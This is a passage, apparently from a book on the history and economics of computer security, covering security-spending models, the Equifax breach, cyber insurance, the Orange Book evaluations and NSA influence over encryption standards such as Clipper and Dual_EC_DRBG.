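| $1 million | 20% | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| $2 million | 13% | $3.3 million | $7.3 million |
| $3 million | 10% | $4.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $4 million | 8% | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |

The firm does best by spending $1 million on security, but everyone together would do best if it spent $3 million. The extra $2 million would halve the chance of a breach, which would save everyone together $4 million in expected losses but save the firm only $1 million. A firm that spent $3 million would be no better off than one that spent nothing. If a court or regulator made the firm pay the $30 million that outsiders lose in any breach, the firm would choose to spend $3 million without being told to. If the firm had only an even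 chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to be $60 million to have the same effect.

Gordon and Loeb's most quoted result is that a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect with no extra security. They proved this for two families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach. In one family, every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion. If the first dollar of security removes x dollars of expected loss, the best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x)/x. This share is small when x is just above 1, because security barely repays its cost, and small again when x is very large, because a little money removes most of the risk. It peaks at 1/e, or 36.8 percent. The other family includes the curve in the table, which has a ceiling of 25 percent, and the firm's $1 million is exactly that share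 of its $4 million expected loss.

These results assume that a firm faces one threat in one period and cares about the average outcome, not how much outcomes could vary. Its spending can make attacks less likely to succeed but not less frequent. The first dollar reduces the risk, each further dollar reduces it by less, and no amount eliminates it. The model also assumes no fixed costs. With fixed costs, the best amount to spend can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. For example, if a $3.9 million system would eliminate a $4 million expected loss and anything cheaper would achieve nothing, the firm should spend 97.5 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also acknowledged that firms have no simple way to work out the probabilities.

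The model also isn't meant for catastrophes or the protection of national assets, so a government can't use it to decide what to spend on protecting its power grid. It does suggest why a firm might rationally neglect its weakest systems. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, it pays to protect information only if the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, extra security costs too much for the small improvement it brings.

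### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, keeps financial records on most adults in the country and sells reports on them to lenders. In March 2017 it received a warning of a critical vulnerability in Apache Struts, free software that its consumer-dispute system relied on. The patch was also free. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours but never checked that they had. Intruders got in and found a file of administrators' passwords stored as plain text. By the time Equifax noticed the intruders in July, they had taken about 147 million names and dates of birth and 145.5 million Social Security numbers, which Americans use as proof of identity.

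Installing the patch would have cost Equifax very little. Even if finding and testing every affected machine had taken 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, the bill would have been $100,000. The breach cost the company about $1.58 billion before tax from 2017 to 2019, after insurance payments, based on figures in its *2020 Annual Report*. About half of this was for legal claims and government investigations. The rest included lawyers' fees, free services for consumers and improvements to Equifax's technology.

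In hindsight, Equifax's own losses were reason enough to install the patch, even ignoring the harm to others. But the company could not have known in advance that this flaw would be the one to cause such losses. *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that Equifax's own investigation also blamed weaknesses in detecting intruders, separating databases from one another and managing data. Fixing all of that is expensive. Equifax (2026) put its overhaul of security and technology at $3 billion, though this paid for more than security. If a manager in 2016 had put the chance of such a breach at 1 percent a year, the expected loss would have been about $16 million a year. Under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling, that would have justified spending less than $6 million a year to prevent a breach.

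In a 2019 settlement with federal and state authorities, Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million. States and territories received $175 million and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received $100 million in civil penalties, a combined total of less than half the company's 2017 profit. The remaining $300 million, plus up to $125 million more if needed, was for the people whose data the intruders had taken.

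Even the full $425 million in that fund came to only $2.89 per victim. The settlement let victims claim $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent protecting themselves, according to the CFPB, the consumer bureau. At that rate, the fund would cover about seven minutes per person. If every victim had spent one hour checking accounts and freezing credit files, their time would have been worth $3.7 billion, more than twice what the breach cost Equifax. Many people surely did nothing, so the true figure may be far lower, but this estimate excludes any money lost to fraud.

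It also leaves out a loss to the American government. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with the theft. A foreign intelligence service can use financial records to find officials with debts, and neither Equifax's accounts nor the consumer fund reflects this loss.

Losing people's data hurt Equifax financially only for a while. Its profit halved in 2018 and it made a loss in 2019, yet its revenue rose in both years and it kept paying dividends. An investor who put $100 into its shares at the start of 2015 had $184 by the end of 2019, compared with $174 from the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Most of the people whose data it lost weren't its paying customers, and they couldn't stop lenders from sending it their records.

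### Why insurers did not close the gap

American officials hoped that insurance would supply the missing incentive. *Computers at Risk* had already called it a financial lever for sound security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would base premiums on how well a customer protected itself. Fire insurers similarly charge less for a building with sprinklers.

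For that to work, an insurer has to know how well the customer is protected, which is as hard for an insurer to judge as for a software buyer. Equifax promised "reasonable" safeguards in its privacy policy while it kept its administrators' passwords in an open file. Insurers also need records of past losses, but in 1991 insurance representatives complained that some victims would give up a claim rather than go public. It was also hard to agree on the value of research data or a mailing list, so an insurer might pay to restore a database from a copy but not to rebuild it from scratch.

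Insurers faced a further problem because many firms ran the same software. An insurer might cover 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the firms run the same program and the danger is a single flaw that would hit them all at once, the average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a $1 billion bill about once a century. It has to hold capital against that or charge much more. Anderson and Moore thought this was one reason the insurance market was still underdeveloped in 2006. They doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance at all if the law had made it responsible for flaws in its products.

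The cyber insurance market has grown considerably since then, and many insurers now ask about specific safeguards before offering cover. Insurers are still wary of losses that would hit many customers at once. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its underwriters to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, which leaves out some of the attacks that worry governments most.

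Even a perfect insurer would have left much of the gap open. If an insurer could see exactly how well the firm in the table was protected and charged a premium equal to its expected loss, the firm would still spend $1 million on security, because that would minimize the total cost of premium and security. The policy covers the firm's own $10 million, so the premium doesn't reflect the outsiders' $30 million unless the law makes the firm liable for it. If the insurer couldn't see the firm's precautions and charged a flat premium, a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to spend anything on security. In practice, firms seldom insure their whole loss. The Star (2018) reported that Equifax expected insurance to cover about $125 million of the $439 million it then thought the breach would cost by the end of that year.

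### Was the insecurity tolerable?

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who also studies the economics of the internet, thinks that security specialists exaggerate the problem. In *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019), he argued that the world had done remarkably well even as breaches multiplied, and that none of the predicted digital catastrophes had happened. Society had coped by adapting methods from the physical world, and he expected such improvised measures to remain adequate. On this view, buyers who ignored security were not making much of a mistake, because the losses were modest and they had other uses for their money.

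Recent totals mostly support him. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, a third more than the year before and about 0.06 percent of American economic output. More than half of the losses came from investment scams and fraudulent business emails, which often involve no software flaw. Many victims never report their losses, but even ten times the reported total would be little more than half a percent of output.

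But single attacks have become very expensive for those they hit. In 2024 criminals shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills, and left hospitals and pharmacies across the United States struggling to get paid. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for that year at about $3.1 billion. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of such events, put the damage at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The British economy absorbed the loss, as Odlyzko would have predicted, but some small suppliers were left without orders. Suppliers and dealers bore part of the loss even though they had no say in how the carmaker protected its computers.

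Modest losses also don't show that firms spend the right amount. In the worked example, the firm's choice causes no catastrophe, but it leaves everyone together $2 million worse off than necessary. Odlyzko explains well why voters and legislators tolerated insecurity for so long, but his argument is a weaker guide to what a hostile government could do. Most of the loss data come from attacks by criminals, who want money and usually reveal themselves to collect it. Stolen state secrets have no market price, and a government that breaks into a power company's network to prepare for a later attack may cause almost no losses until it decides to use that access.

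## How government standards and purchasing failed to produce secure products

A government that wants more secure software than the market offers can specify what it wants and promise to buy it. The US Department of Defense tried this on and off for about thirty years. It ended up with dozens of certificates for ordinary commercial products and very few of the highly secure systems it wanted.

### The Ware and Anderson reports

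Until the 1960s, a military office could protect a computer by locking it in a vault and running one job at a time. Time-sharing ended this by letting many people use the same machine at once from distant terminals, with their programs sharing its memory. The problem was particularly awkward for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose flights mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers but included a few that were secret. It wanted to handle them all on one system that people without security clearances could also use.

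In 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware Report, the task force concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if only cleared people used the system, from guarded terminals over protected lines, but not if uncleared people used the same system over ordinary lines. It added that the computer industry would eventually have to supply suitable safeguards. But the Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975, so most of the industry had no access to it, as Ware explained in his foreword to the 1979 reissue.

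In 1972 Roger Schell, an Air Force major who thought Ware's group had described many problems but hardly any solutions, commissioned a second study. James P. Anderson, a consultant (not Ross Anderson), wrote it up for a panel of experts. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that insecure computers cost the Air Force about $100 million a year. This was the cost of working around machines that nobody trusted, for example by running separate computers for separate levels of secrecy, or by clearing every user for the most secret file on the system. It included no damage from break-ins. The panel guessed that such practices made an average system about 40 percent more expensive. On that assumption, a yearly bill of $347 million was about $99 million more than secure systems would have cost. The estimate depends heavily on the 40 percent figure, and the panel's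 range for individual systems ran from 10 percent to over 100 percent.

The panel also estimated that an attack by someone who already had an account and could write programs would cost less than $3,000 for almost any commercial system as delivered. Most of that would pay for a month of a knowledgeable person's time. Repairing the known flaws would cost the defender about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to only $8,000. The panel was thinking of a real case in which a test team broke into a large system, its maker and its user spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes, and a second attempt succeeded in less than a person-week. The panel believed that only a new design, at more than $10 million for each type of system, would keep such an attacker out.

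That design would depend on a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to read or change a file or start another program, the monitor checks whether the person using the program has permission, and blocks the request if not. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that no request bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The software that does this job is called a *security kernel*. A small trusted core of this kind would have helped Brian.

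Honeywell's GCOS III operating system shows how far commercial products of the time were from this. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of the memory, but this check was switched off whenever the operating system did something for the user, such as reading a file, so requests could bypass it. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, later built a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions.

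### Project Guardian

Schell had a full-sized candidate in Multics, the time-sharing system that Honeywell sold and MIT had helped create. But its core had grown to about 44,000 lines of code, with 10,000 more in trusted programs outside it, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*. Some of this code was in the core only because it ran faster there. Project Guardian, funded by the Air Force, Honeywell and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, was supposed to move such code out and leave a kernel that people could check. Prototypes suggested that this would halve the core but make Multics noticeably slower.

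By 1976 the funding had collapsed, with the redesign still at an early stage. The fullest account is Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner sat on Anderson's panel, later managed a secure-system project at the computer maker Digital, and then led Microsoft's programme for writing safer software. He recalls that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that headquarters never fully supported the project. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, suggest that Air Force leaders may also have doubted whether their service should pay to solve a problem shared by the whole Defense Department. Van Vleck writes that the order to stop the Air Force's computer security research came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. These accounts differ about who made the decision, but in all of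 them the work stopped before anyone had built the secure version of Multics and could test whether it worked.

Anderson's panel had warned against waiting for industry. It said that commercial designers dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for most of their customers, and that there was little hope they would produce security technology unprompted. But Lipner points out that the panel expected the government to finish the research, ask for bids and receive secure systems from capable suppliers, as if it were ordering aircraft. The panel hardly considered that computer makers by then had a commercial market much larger than the government's.

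### The Orange Book

Stephen Walker, who had run computer security research at ARPA and moved to the Secretary of Defense's office in 1978, took that market more seriously. Under his plan, companies would design their own products and the government would grade them. Computer makers disliked this less than building to official specifications. After a struggle over which agency should do the grading, the job went to a new centre inside the NSA. The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a military standard in December 1985.

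The Orange Book had seven classes, and a product had to meet the requirements of its own class and all lower ones. Officials gave the examples below in 1982, before any product had been graded. The last column comes from Lipner's table of completed evaluations. It includes a few databases and network components, and counts some products several times because each new version could be evaluated separately.

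| Class | Main demands | Example given in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | Unevaluated products | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who may see their files | Unix and most mature operating systems | 1 |
| C2 | Logs of who did what; no leftover data in new files | Add-on security software for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, and rules that users cannot override | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS | 28 |
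| B2 | A formal statement of the security policy; a search for hidden ways to leak data | Multics, as the Pentagon used it | 6 |
| B3 | A core with nothing in it but security functions | Multics, if Project Guardian had succeeded | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design obeys the policy | SCOMP, a small Honeywell system | 4 |

The most important step was from C to B. In a C system, a user who can read a file may pass it to anyone. In a B system, the computer enforces two rules, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE had worked out in the early 1970s. Nobody may read a file above their clearance, and a program that can read secret files may not write to less secret ones. Without the second rule, a general might run a harmless-looking utility that copied a secret file into an unclassified one, where a spy could read it.

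Even class A1 required proof only of the design, not of the code customers would run. Proving code took too long. On one early project, trained specialists managed two to six lines a day, a rate at which a 10,000-line kernel would have taken about 1,700 to 5,000 working days. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the main tools for automated proof, called it a travesty to prove a design and leave the code unchecked. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics, replied that proving code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that the biggest gains came from finding mistakes in the design.

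The Orange Book was written in the expectation that companies would have their existing products rated C2 and then quickly add what B1 required. Staff at the centre nicknamed B1 "mandatory access control training wheels", because they thought the real work would begin at B2.

### Three years for a grade

A company that wanted a product rated signed an agreement with the centre and handed over its design documents. A team of government staff and contractors compared the product with the criteria, tested its security functions, tried to break in and wrote a report. If the product passed, the centre added it to a public list.

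The evaluation of Multics began in December 1982. Over six months in 1984 the team confirmed 70 flaws. Three-quarters of them were not exploitable, but five gave an ordinary user control of the whole system. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert on the team, had been confident that it would find nothing serious. All the flaws were programming errors rather than design errors, and Honeywell fixed the ones that mattered. An evaluation at this level could therefore make a product safer, but it could not keep the product on sale. Multics got its B2 rating in the summer of 1985, and its owner cancelled it in June 1986, the same month the final report appeared.

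At the lower classes, companies complained that they couldn't tell what the evaluators wanted. RACF, IBM's access-control software, had been an official example of class C2, but the evaluators gave it only C1. The problem was apparently that a newly created file could contain data from a deleted one, and IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the computer down too much. IBM could have foreseen this dispute, since the requirement was in the published criteria. Other disputes were harder to foresee. Class C2 required controls over "named objects", which clearly included files, but it was unclear whether they also included the channels through which two running programs exchange messages. Evaluators and companies posted more than 2,500 entries on such questions in an online forum. Marvin Schaefer, one of the officials behind the criteria, later admitted that the people who wrote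 them had not realised how ambiguous the wording was.

The evaluators also demanded more design documents for C2 and B1 products than the Orange Book seemed to require, arguing that they couldn't understand a system without them. Companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators after the fact, and their own programmers didn't use them. Earl Boebert, who managed Honeywell's side of the Multics evaluation, also described "criteria creep". As attackers improved, evaluators read the same words more strictly, so a company that applied in 1983 had to spend more than a competitor that had applied in 1981. But if the centre had frozen its interpretations, it would have been approving products on the basis of outdated threats.

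All this made evaluation too slow for commercial products. Companies typically needed three to six years to develop and release a product, and evaluation tended to come late in that cycle. According to the National Academies, the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year by 1990, often with staff who had little experience of complex systems. One of them told the Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." An evaluation as long as that of Multics could take up most of a product's useful life, and some ratings came out after the company had replaced the product. Delays were worse at the top of the rating scale. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991.

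A rating also covered only the version and setup that the evaluators had examined. In the summer of 1996, Windows NT had a C2 rating and the armed forces were increasingly using it, but the rating was valid only for a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

### Secure systems without buyers

By October 1990 the centre had rated 20 systems, 13 in class C2. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company dropped the mathematical proofs. IBM made a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers, and then gave it to a consulting firm that Walker had founded.

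Digital's project was the most ambitious of those that failed. The company wanted to put a security kernel under the operating systems of its popular VAX computers and have it rated A1. To guard against sabotage, its engineers kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and never connected it to the company's network. They began work in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and started full trials with customers in late 1989. The trials went well, and the team believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

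Lipner, the manager in charge, still cancelled the system in 1990. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive. To save time, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Digital had plans to address these problems but did not expect to earn the money back, partly because the State Department's export rules for B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues disagreed and thought there were enough buyers.

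MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building a system to this standard and having it evaluated took years, so the system was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. Agencies bought cheaper, newer products instead, and the low sales raised the price of each copy further.

### What agencies asked for and what they bought

In July 1987 a federal committee tried to create demand for secure products by requiring agencies and their contractors to install C2 protections on every shared computer that held classified or sensitive information. The policy gave them five years and was known as "C2 by '92". It was much less ambitious than the plan in 1983, when C2 was meant to be the starting point.

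Companies did have their products evaluated. Lipner's table shows 30 evaluations up to the end of 1992 and 46 afterwards, including 17 in 1994. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems rated, and eventually an agency could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Officials therefore complied without having to prioritize security over anything else.

Federal agencies were inconsistent about security when they had to choose what to buy. For *Computers at Risk*, the National Academies' committee collected 30 requests that agencies had sent to suppliers in 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civilian agencies. Five had no security requirement at all. In thirteen, agencies told suppliers to follow the government's security standards, but in three of the five defence requests among these, they did not say which Orange Book class they wanted. Agencies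 asked for access controls in thirteen requests and audit logs in only six. The sample was small, and the committee did not claim it was representative.

Agencies also sometimes dropped requirements after writing them. A supplier could object that a strict rule limited competition. The Air Force once dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product on the market met it. That was reasonable if it needed the computers that year, but it also showed manufacturers that they could ignore C2 and still sell to the Air Force. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would issue requests with strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down." The National Academies found that even agencies supposed to buy rated products tended to take whatever was available, useful and compatible with their existing equipment.

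### Was the government too small a customer, or an unreliable one?

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a part of the market to change how companies built their products, and that it asked for features that neither commercial customers nor its own agencies valued. The purchase requests suggest another explanation, which many suppliers favoured: companies did build some of what the government had asked for, but the government failed to buy it.

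Both sides had reason to favor their own explanation. Lipner had cancelled Digital's system himself, and that decision looks right if the market was never large enough. The suppliers would rather blame their customers than their own late and slow products.

There is good evidence that the features were wrong. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than from reading them, and they had no hierarchy of clearances for a B system to enforce. The rules caused trouble even in the armed forces, where an email system that applied them proved almost unusable. Under the second rule, for example, an officer who has a secret message open cannot send an unclassified reply from the same program, even to confirm a lunch. Designers had to exempt some programs from the rules, and each exemption added another program that had to be free of flaws.

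The STU-III, a telephone for secret conversations, is the best evidence for the opposing view because it shows that steady government buying could produce a secure product. In the 1980s the NSA wanted a cheaper secure phone and involved manufacturers in the design from the beginning. Five companies competed, and three went on to make the phone less than three years after the contracts were awarded. The price of a secure phone fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000, and in 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand more, most of them to lend to its contractors.

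But a secure phone does one thing, and the government was its main customer. An operating system has to run whatever programs its users need, and by 1990 most of those users were businesses. If the Pentagon had ordered a few hundred of Digital's systems, it would probably have better protected some of its most secret work, at a high price and without Ethernet. But the software everyone else used would probably have been no different.

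The most secure systems disappeared because agencies didn't buy them, but that doesn't explain why the C2 products, which agencies bought in large numbers, remained easy to break into.

The government largely got what it had asked for in those products. Class C2 was mostly a list of features. Such features are now common, and Lipner thinks the Orange Book probably deserves some credit for that, though companies might have added them anyway. But an evaluator could easily have confirmed that UNIX had file access rules and still missed the movemail flaw that let the Berkeley intruder bypass them.

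### The Common Criteria

The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. European officials also objected that the Orange Book tied features to assurance. A device with one simple function might be easy to check thoroughly, but it couldn't get a high rating without all the features that rating required. The officials preferred to grade features and assurance separately. One of the people behind the Orange Book thought this would confuse buyers, who would pick whatever they liked and "get hurt real bad".

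The Europeans mostly prevailed. In 1999 the participating governments adopted the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced both the American and the European schemes. The Pentagon formally cancelled the Orange Book in October 2002, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. By 2015, 17 countries were evaluating products under the new standard and nine more accepted the results, so companies at least didn't have to repeat the process in each country.

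The evaluations changed little at first. Companies still wrote long design documents for the evaluators and argued about interpretations. From the late 1990s, independent researchers found and published flaws in commercial products, and it became obvious that evaluated products stood up to attack no better than others. By 2005 the people running some of the national schemes were questioning whether the process worked. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and replaced them with narrow lists of security features and tests to confirm that each feature works.

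In early 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. From then on it would test only specific functions, such as whether a computer locks an account after too many wrong passwords. It had stopped trying to provide what Anderson's panel had wanted, which was evidence that no program could get around such a control.

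## How intelligence agencies came to depend on insecure systems

The centre that graded products under the Orange Book belonged to the NSA, whose larger job was to read other countries' communications. So when the agency learned of a flaw in a product, its defensive staff wanted the maker to fix it, while its spies wanted to use it to break into foreign computers.

For most of the twentieth century, the NSA's work protecting American communications seldom conflicted with its work spying on foreign ones. Governments built their own cipher machines, so the agency could strengthen American machines and attack Soviet ones. That separation ended when governments began using the same commercial systems. If the Russian foreign ministry and the US Treasury both run Windows, a flaw that lets the NSA into one may let Russia's spies into the other. The NSA also came to need such flaws more as encryption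 spread, because a spy who can't read a message in transit may still be able to read it on the sender's computer.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to influence the design of commercial products, partly to make them easier to exploit. It had also budgeted $25 million to buy information about software flaws from private sellers.

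### NSDD-145 and the reaction in Congress

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government telephone and computer systems. He could examine those systems for weaknesses if the department concerned agreed, and he approved all security standards. The directive covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. Under the directive, officials were also to advise private companies and, where appropriate, help them.

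There was a good argument for putting someone in charge of federal computer security. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) reports that GAO, Congress's auditors, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies. All 25 were open to abuse, and only five had even some physical, technical and administrative protection. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step but warned that agencies might not know who was responsible for what. The NSA had wanted the job. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, published by the privacy group EPIC, quotes a memo in which an NSA official said the agency had "engineered" the directive.

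Opposition grew in October 1986, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a second directive that expanded the meaning of "sensitive" to cover a wide range of economic, financial and technological information. Raymond Kammer of the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that wrote federal computer standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. The company behind Nexis, a database of news and public documents, feared restrictions on material that people could already read in print. BankAmerica complained about the NSA's plan to stop endorsing DES, the standard cipher that banks used to protect money transfers. The White House withdrew Poindexter's directive in March 1987.

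William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that a civilian programme would duplicate his agency's work, but Congress created one through the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). The Act made the Bureau of Standards responsible for writing security standards for unclassified federal systems, and required it to draw on the NSA's guidelines where it judged them suitable. The White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990) cancelled NSDD-145 and limited the NSA director's role to systems that handled classified information or served military or intelligence purposes.

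Most witnesses had worried about secrecy and military control. They said much less about whether the NSA might prefer to leave some flaws unfixed.

Congress had given the bureau the responsibility, but the expertise remained at the NSA. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bureau's new duties would cost $4 million to $5 million a year. In 1990 the bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had $2.5 million for its entire security programme, according to the National Research Council. The NSA's budget was around $10 billion, though most of that paid for spying. When the bureau was developing DES in the 1970s, it always had fewer than 1 percent as many people working on cryptography as the NSA. It had also sponsored none of the basic research on secure operating systems.

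NIST therefore kept turning to the NSA for help. In a 1989 agreement, it promised to use the NSA's expertise "to the greatest extent possible" in protecting unclassified data and not to create a competing product rating system. EPIC regards the agreement as an attempt to give the NSA back the authority that Congress had taken away. The National Research Council called the NSA's influence substantial but not always direct. Either way, NIST would have had difficulty recognizing bad advice from the NSA.

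### Encryption weak enough to export

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number called a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s, American export law treated encryption as a weapon. A company could fairly easily get permission to sell software abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In January 1996, a student at MIT found one of these keys in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key, the length used in DES, would have taken it about 2,700 years.

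The law let companies sell encryption of any strength to Americans. But the big software companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of each product was expensive. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that many therefore sold the weak version to everybody. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, put 128-bit encryption in the boxed copies it sold in American shops and 40-bit encryption in the downloadable copy, which was the one Americans mostly used. Microsoft shipped a new version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace with something stronger if they knew and cared enough to do so.

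U.S. controls on encryption exports were partly meant to influence what companies sold at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used them this way because it could not limit encryption within the United States. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the country.

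The council thought the intelligence agencies had gained something from the controls. American products dominated the world market, few foreign companies offered anything comparable, and much of the traffic that the agencies intercepted was not encrypted. But the major powers already used their own ciphers, which the controls could not restrict. Few people anywhere used encryption in the mid-1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the controls and how much to lack of interest.

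The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the president moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient system in 1996, and the administration eased the rules for 56-bit products in 1998. By 2000, most limits on ordinary commercial products were gone.

The weak encryption itself stayed in use much longer. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe an attack they developed in 2015 on web servers that still supported a 1990s export mode. An attacker positioned between a browser and such a server could trick them into using the old mode. Its security depended on a large prime number, and most servers used one of two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of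 the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent, or about 45,000, were vulnerable.

The paper "Imperfect Forward Secrecy" estimated that a government could afford the computing needed to break a 1,024-bit prime, a length then widely considered safe for encryption. Breaking one common prime would expose traffic to 18 percent of popular secure sites, and breaking another would expose 66 percent of virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use between offices. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with the agency having done this. If it did, it knew of a serious weakness in equipment that American companies relied on and did not warn them.

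### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that two Clipper chips had to exchange a field of data before they could communicate. This field contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. With a court order, the police could obtain the two halves, recover the chip's key, and use it to decrypt the call.

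Clipper was stronger than DES against anyone but the government, because its 80-bit keys allowed about 17 million times as many possibilities. But the government kept a store of the keys, and a spy who copied it could decrypt calls from every Clipper chip in the country. Buyers also had to trust a cipher whose design was secret.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the chip's police access. The receiving chip checked the special field with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could find a fake field that passed by trying about 65,000 of them. The user could then encrypt a call with the NSA's strong cipher, and the police would be unable to decrypt it. NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its goals and that nobody had to use it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), the NSA said it had known about the attack all along, and by July the administration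 was backing away from the chip.

Hardly anyone bought Clipper, so it did little direct damage, but it discouraged alternatives for a while. AT&T, for example, had planned to sell a device that secured telephone calls with DES, and switched to Clipper at the government's urging.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Clipper's back door was public, but seven years after the export controls largely ended, two Microsoft researchers noticed a possible secret back door in a NIST standard.

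Computers make keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. In each round the generator took a secret number r and calculated two new points:

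- rP, which it used to make the secret for the next round
- rQ, most of which it gave out as random bits

Working backwards from rQ to r is practically impossible. But suppose someone chose the two points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. That person could multiply the published point by d and get

d × rQ = r × dQ = rP

which is the secret for the next round. From there, they could predict everything the generator would produce. The generator left out 16 bits of each point, but this only meant trying up to 65,536 possibilities.

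In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out a possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Whoever chose one of its constants could also know a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of knowing that number, and nobody has published it, but the standard did not explain where the constant had come from. In 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to get a weakness into the standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

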